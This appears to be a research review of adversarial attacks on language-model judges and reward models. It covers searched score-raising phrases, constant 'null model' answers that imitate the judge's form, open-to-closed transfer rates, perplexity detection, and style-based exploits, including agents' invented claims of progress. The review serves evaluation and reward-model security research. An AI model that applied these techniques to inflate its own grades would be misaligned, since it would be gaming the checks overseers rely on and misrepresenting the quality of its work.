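The greedy search tried every word in an English word list as an ending for a sample of texts and kept the word that raised the average grade most. It repeated this to add further words, up to four in total. With about 20,000 words and 40 sample texts, a four-word phrase takes about 3.2 million gradings. An attacker can run these on a small model at home, but would struggle to do so through someone else's interface. The resulting phrases were mostly strings of obscure words of praise or agreement.

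The team tested the phrases on new texts from two collections, one with 16 summaries of each news article and one with six replies to each conversation. Judges graded each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality or one aspect of it. On FlanT5-xl itself, adding four words raised a summary's average overall grade from 3.73 to 4.74. The attacked summary almost always ranked first among the 16 for its article (average rank 1.03).

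The table shows the average rank of an attacked text on the three target models, first with one added word and then with four. A phrase with no effect gives a rank of 3.5 for replies and 8.5 for summaries, and a higher number means the phrase backfired.

| Quality graded | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, continuity with the conversation | 1.02 / 1.17 | 1.23 / 1.22 | 1.21 / 1.86 |
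| Replies, overall | 1.57 / 1.09 | 3.11 / 2.98 | 2.64 / 3.79 |
| Summaries, overall | 8.31 / 2.30 | 8.41 / 10.46 | 8.32 / 9.48 |

The phrase for continuity fooled all three targets. A single word raised GPT-3.5's average grade from 3.02 to 4.85. (The same scores appear in the paper under both FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5, so one table is a copying error. Every entry is a multiple of 1/48, as averages of whole-number grades over the 48 test conversations would be. Only GPT-3.5 returned whole-number grades, so the scores are almost certainly its own.)

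Phrases for overall quality transferred much less well. The four-word phrase for summaries raised Llama 2's average grade from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. GPT-3.5's grades for continuity nearly match the claim in the paper's abstract that transferred phrases can draw maximum scores whatever the text, but the grades for most other combinations do not.

Longer phrases often did worse on GPT-3.5. Its average grade for the overall quality of replies rose from 2.57 to 3.61 with three added words, then fell to 2.36 with four. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases start to fit quirks of the surrogate. Less constrained searches seem to have the same problem on images, where attacks optimised on one model rarely worked on another.

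The team also attacked UniEval, a model trained to grade summaries. Even with direct access to it, the search mostly lowered its scores, and the average for overall quality fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Only fluency rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. UniEval's resistance is encouraging because it is closer to a reward model than a prompted judge is. But a simple word-by-word search is a weak test, whereas reinforcement learning found high-scoring nonsense for two highly ranked reward models.

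### Single grades and pairwise comparisons

Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool. Adding four words raised the chance that FlanT5-xl preferred the attacked text over another from 50% to 51–57%, depending on the task. In this format, the attacked summaries ranked 6th to 8th out of 16 on average.

These phrases also had little effect on Llama 2 and Mistral, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the attack barely worked on the source model. The team didn't test pairwise comparison on GPT-3.5 because of the cost, so the study has no evidence about closed judges in this format.

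Pairwise judges may resist the attack partly because they see each pair in both orders, so the phrase has to make the judge answer "the first" when the attacked text comes first and "the second" when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this by always putting the attacked text in the same position. The best average rank was still only 6.17 out of 16, so the swap explains little of the difference. They also suggest that a judge grading one text alone can end up with input it handles poorly, whereas a second text gives it an ordinary one for comparison.

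Pairwise comparison is not always safer than separate grading, though. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge called Kev-4B in both formats by rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone without changing its content. Kev-4B kept its verdict in 44% to 70% of cases when it graded answers separately, but in only 7% to 40% when it chose between them. Separate grading was more vulnerable to answers that included claims about their own quality, which reversed about 25% of its correct verdicts, and to lengthening the worse answer.

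### Constant answers that win benchmarks

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. They submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. Two of the benchmarks use pairwise comparison, and the attacks succeeded on both.

Persuasive texts, which praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's own form won 59.5%, because GPT-4 could not tell which parts of the form were real answers. The benchmark's correction for answer length raised this to 76.8%. Adding an opening string found by random search raised the corrected win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model scored 83.0, about the same as the best real model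 (82.6). On MT-Bench, where the judge grades answers one at a time, it scored 9.55 out of 10, compared with 8.96 for the best real model.

Zheng and colleagues use "transferable" to mean that their text works on questions the search never used. They ran the random search on GPT-4 itself, with only four to ten public questions for each benchmark. Their results therefore show that one text can win on almost any question, but are not direct evidence of transfer between judges.

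The attack also relies on the judge's tendency to prefer the first answer, which decides the result once the judge takes both answers to be empty. Swapping the order of the answers should cancel this tendency, but Zheng and colleagues designed the text to win in either position. Judges also accept some near-empty answers as correct, which is a related weakness, although those answers don't imitate the form.

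### Transfer rates between open and closed judges

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) has the most complete table of transfer rates. The study used three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced.

Three of their four attacks are handwritten: a plain instruction to award a high score, the same instruction after a string of rare words, and an instruction disguised as relevant content. The fourth uses a genetic algorithm that searched for effective text using a model's responses. The table gives success rates in percent with the published 95% intervals. The last two rows are the rates without any transfer.

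| Source and target | Plain instruction | Rare words | Disguised instruction | Searched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | 62.6 ± 4.4 | 50.5 ± 4.0 | 61.0 ± 4.3 | 58.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open to closed | 28.7 ± 3.0 | 22.4 | 32.5 ± 3.2 | 35.2 ± 3.3 |
| Closed to open | 45.3 ± 3.8 | 38.6 ± 3.5 | 49.7 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 4.1 |
| Closed to closed | 25.2 ± 2.8 | 20.8 ± 2.6 | 29.4 ± 3.1 | 31.8 ± 3.2 |
| Direct attack on open models | 61.4 ± 4.3 | 50.6 ± 4.0 | 61.0 ± 4.3 | 68.1 ± 4.6 |
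| Direct attack on closed models | 31.1 ± 3.1 | 27.0 ± 2.9 | 39.9 ± 3.5 | 44.3 ± 3.7 |

An attack counts as a success if it moves the score by at least 2 points in either direction or changes the verdict. This includes drops in score, which would not help an attacker. The paper does not report how often harmless additions of similar length move a judge's score that far.

The transfer rates between open models, 50% to 63%, almost equal the success rates of direct attacks, so they mostly measure how easy the targets are to fool. This weakens Maloyan and Namiot's interpretation of the rates as a sign of common vulnerabilities. If two open models fell for the handwritten attacks on the same texts, an attack that had already fooled one would fool the other more often than average.

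Handwritten attacks succeeded on closed models slightly less often when they had been selected for working on an open model than when they had not. This is odd, and suggests that the transfer and direct tests differed in some other way.

Only the searched text is learned on the source model, so it is the right test of the surrogate method. It fooled closed judges in 35.2% of cases when the search used open models, and in 44.3% when the search had access to the closed judge. Using a surrogate therefore loses only about a fifth of the successes. The closed judges' greater resistance lowers the success rate more than using a surrogate does.

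The intervals may also be too narrow. The paper reports margins of around 4 points, but each success rate for a single model is based on 200 trials, which gives a margin of about 7 points for rates near 50%.

Maloyan and Namiot also tested committees, which decided verdicts by majority vote and numerical scores by the median. Searched text fooled a mixed committee of five 26.8% of the time and a committee of seven 19.3% of the time. These rates don't fit the single-judge rates. Searched text fooled the five judges in the study between 43% and 74% of the time, so on average it fooled 2.9 of them. If the judges failed independently, it would fool at least three of the five 66% of the time. Even in the case most favourable to the committee, where it always fooled either exactly two judges or all five, it would fool a majority 31% of the time.

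Taking medians might block some further attacks, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The paper also lists only five models, too few for a committee of seven. The claim that mixed committees provide strong protection therefore needs an independent test.

### Answers that look better without being better

A person who reads an answer will usually notice phrases or instructions added to it. Alazraki and colleagues instead give the instructions learned from Command R+'s grades to the answering model, so its answers contain no foreign text. The table shows how other judges graded the answers of Command R7B, the smallest answering model. For comparison, the team also appended the phrase that Raina and colleagues learned for the overall quality of replies.

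| Judge | No attack | Added phrase | Learned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (source) | 7.29 | 7.41 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.33 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.06 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 8.94 | 9.44 |

The learned instructions raised grades by 0.31 to 0.49 points on the three new judges, which is 48% to 77% of the gain on Command R+. The added phrase lowered the grades from all three. The comparison is not quite fair because the phrase had been learned on a different surrogate for a different task, but it shows that a phrase that fooled several models in one study can fail in another setting. On Arena-Hard, a different benchmark, the learned instructions gained 3.5 points out of 100 with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

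The team's own checks suggest that the higher grades did not reflect better answers. Expert annotators rated the attacked answers 6.24 out of 10 on average and the ordinary ones 6.22, without knowing which were which. In mathematics and reasoning, 44.2% of the attacked answers were correct, compared with 45.9% of the ordinary ones. With only 240 ratings on each side, annotators could have missed a real improvement of a few tenths of a point, so the gain on GPT-4o-mini is less clearly an exploit than the one on Command R+. Still, much of the gain on other judges looks like a transferred exploit.

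The attacked answers to mathematics and reasoning questions had more clearly structured steps, usually in separate paragraphs with headings. Alazraki and colleagues think this layout alone may have raised the grades. If so, the result supports the prediction that exploits based on visible style transfer more widely than strings of unusual words.

### Detecting the added text

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. Raina and colleagues computed it as the average negative log probability per token,

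−(1/n) · log P(x)

where n is the number of tokens in the text x and P is the probability that the base version of Mistral 7B assigns to it. They marked a text as attacked if this number exceeded a threshold. On test sets where half the texts contained an attack phrase, the best threshold gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.70 to 0.82. The paper calls this fairly effective. But marking every text as attacked would already give 0.67 on such a set.

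In the best case, the detector caught 85.1% of attacked texts, and 78.5% of the texts it marked had been attacked, so it also marked about 23% of the unattacked texts. If only one text in 100 were attacked, it would wrongly mark about 27 unattacked texts for every attack it caught.

Alazraki and colleagues measured perplexity over stretches of 10 tokens, so that a few strange words would stand out even in a long ordinary answer. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of ordinary answers. This filter missed only 4% of the answers with the added phrase, but 90% of those produced with learned instructions.

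People were no better at detecting the learned instructions. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks labelled 97% of the answers with the added phrase as attacked, but only 14% of those written under learned instructions. They also labelled 12% of ordinary answers as attacked, so they could hardly tell ordinary answers from those written under learned instructions.

The KL penalty has an effect similar to a perplexity filter, so exploits that survive training against a reward model should resemble the well-formatted answers. Those answers are harder to detect, and in Alazraki and colleagues' comparison they transferred better than the added phrases.

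### Newer judges, and judges that reason first

Most of the judges above date from 2023 or 2024. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) attacked five later ones: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their program started from a good answer and repeatedly chose one of eight style changes, such as a different length or tone, for a helper model to make. It learned from the judge's grades which changes worked, and after 25 rounds it had raised the grades by 1.3 to 2.0 points on average.

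Yang and colleagues then had each judge grade the answers optimised against each of the others. Nobody has published a comparison of every source and target for reward models. The transfer rates were low and depended on direction. Qwen3 was hard to fool with answers optimised against other judges, but answers optimised against Qwen3 fooled other judges relatively often. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to fool.

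The low transfer is surprising because longer answers and more italics raised grades from all five judges, according to the team's estimates of how 18 style features affected their grading. But Gemini and Qwen3 rewarded special characters such as symbols, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. An attack won't transfer if much of its gain comes from features that judges treat differently.

The test probably lowers the measured transfer rate too. The program keeps the answers that its source judge graded highest, so part of the gain may be luck that does not carry over to another judge. A transfer also counts only if the target judge grades the new answer strictly higher than the original, which is harder when the original already had a high grade.

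Other recent tests of transfer to closed models give mixed results. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) optimised text on Llama 3.1 8B to push an item up a list sorted by a language model. The item's average rank was 3.37 on that model and within about half a rank of that on three other open models, but it fell to 5.76 on GPT-5.1. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) altered images to raise the grades given by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and reports that the same images fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In contrast, the image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models. Raising a grade may be easier than making a model answer a harmful request.

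Current closed judges share at least one large weakness. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested judges including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, both with and without reasoning. When the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone, most judges kept their verdict in only 9% to 42% of cases. They were much less sensitive to length, and lengthening the worse answer changed only 1% to 6% of pairwise verdicts. The tone test makes good answers score worse but doesn't make bad ones score better, so it shows a shared bias but not yet an exploit. Still, a policy trained against any of these judges would be rewarded for avoiding emotional language, even when it suited the request.

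Reasoning before scoring has not reliably protected judges. Style changes raised the grades given by two reasoning models in Yang and colleagues' study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by 1.36 and 1.91 points, compared with 1.35 for Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason first. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) studied judges that read an AI agent's own account of its reasoning to decide whether it has completed a task. More reasoning by the judge helped against changes of style, but gave only limited help against invented claims of progress. Other defences, such as warning the judge about manipulation, reduced wrong reversals by up to 30% to 40%, but judges then recognised 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the real successes, apparently because they had become stricter without getting better at telling real progress from fake.

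Long reasoning can even make weak judges less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges different personalities in their prompts, some of them meant to distort their verdicts. The accuracy of Qwen3 14B, which gave short answers, varied by only 0.08 percentage points. Phi-4-mini, which was allowed 8,192 tokens of reasoning, fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when told to be strict, because its reasoning led it to abandon correct verdicts. This is indirect evidence about exploits, since an attacker who only writes answers cannot change the judge's instructions.

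### What source and target have in common

An attack transfers only if the surrogate and the closed judge share some weakness. That weakness might lie in the scoring format, in how models interpret instructions and rubrics, or in patterns learned from similar training text.

Zheng and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that the format matters. They had GPT-4 compare persuasive texts and an imitation of the judge's form with the same rival answers. Both attacks were constant, irrelevant answers, but only the imitation won. GPT-4 therefore resisted flattery and commands but could not tell the form from the answers pasted into it. Any judge that reads answers pasted into a form could have this problem, though the experiment tested only GPT-4.

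Raina and colleagues also isolated the effect of format by having the same surrogate grade texts singly and in pairs. But format cannot fully explain their transfer results, which also depended on the words and the task. All their target models graded on the same five-point scale, yet the phrase for continuity fooled every one of them and the phrase for summaries fooled only Llama 2.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) comes closest to testing whether judges apply rubrics the same way. It kept the rubric and adversarial answer fixed in each of 60 cases and changed only the judge, using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The verdict on whether the answer had exploited the rubric never changed. A flawed rubric may therefore mislead any competent judge that follows it, so adding a second judge with the same rubric may help little. But only 10 of the 60 cases contained a confirmed violation. Even with no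 changes in those 10, the true rate of disagreement on such cases could be as high as 26%. All three judges also came from Anthropic.

None of these studies tests the effect of shared training text. Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's attacks transfer well because other developers trained their models on text that Qwen models wrote, but they did not examine the training data. A proper test would be to train several copies of one model on grades or answers from different sources and compare which exploits they share.

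The distinction matters for reward models because a trained reward model has no form or written rubric, so imitating the judge's form should not work on it. Changes of style could still fool it, however, because it scores each response on its own, like a judge that grades answers singly, and learns from many of the same kinds of text as the judges do.
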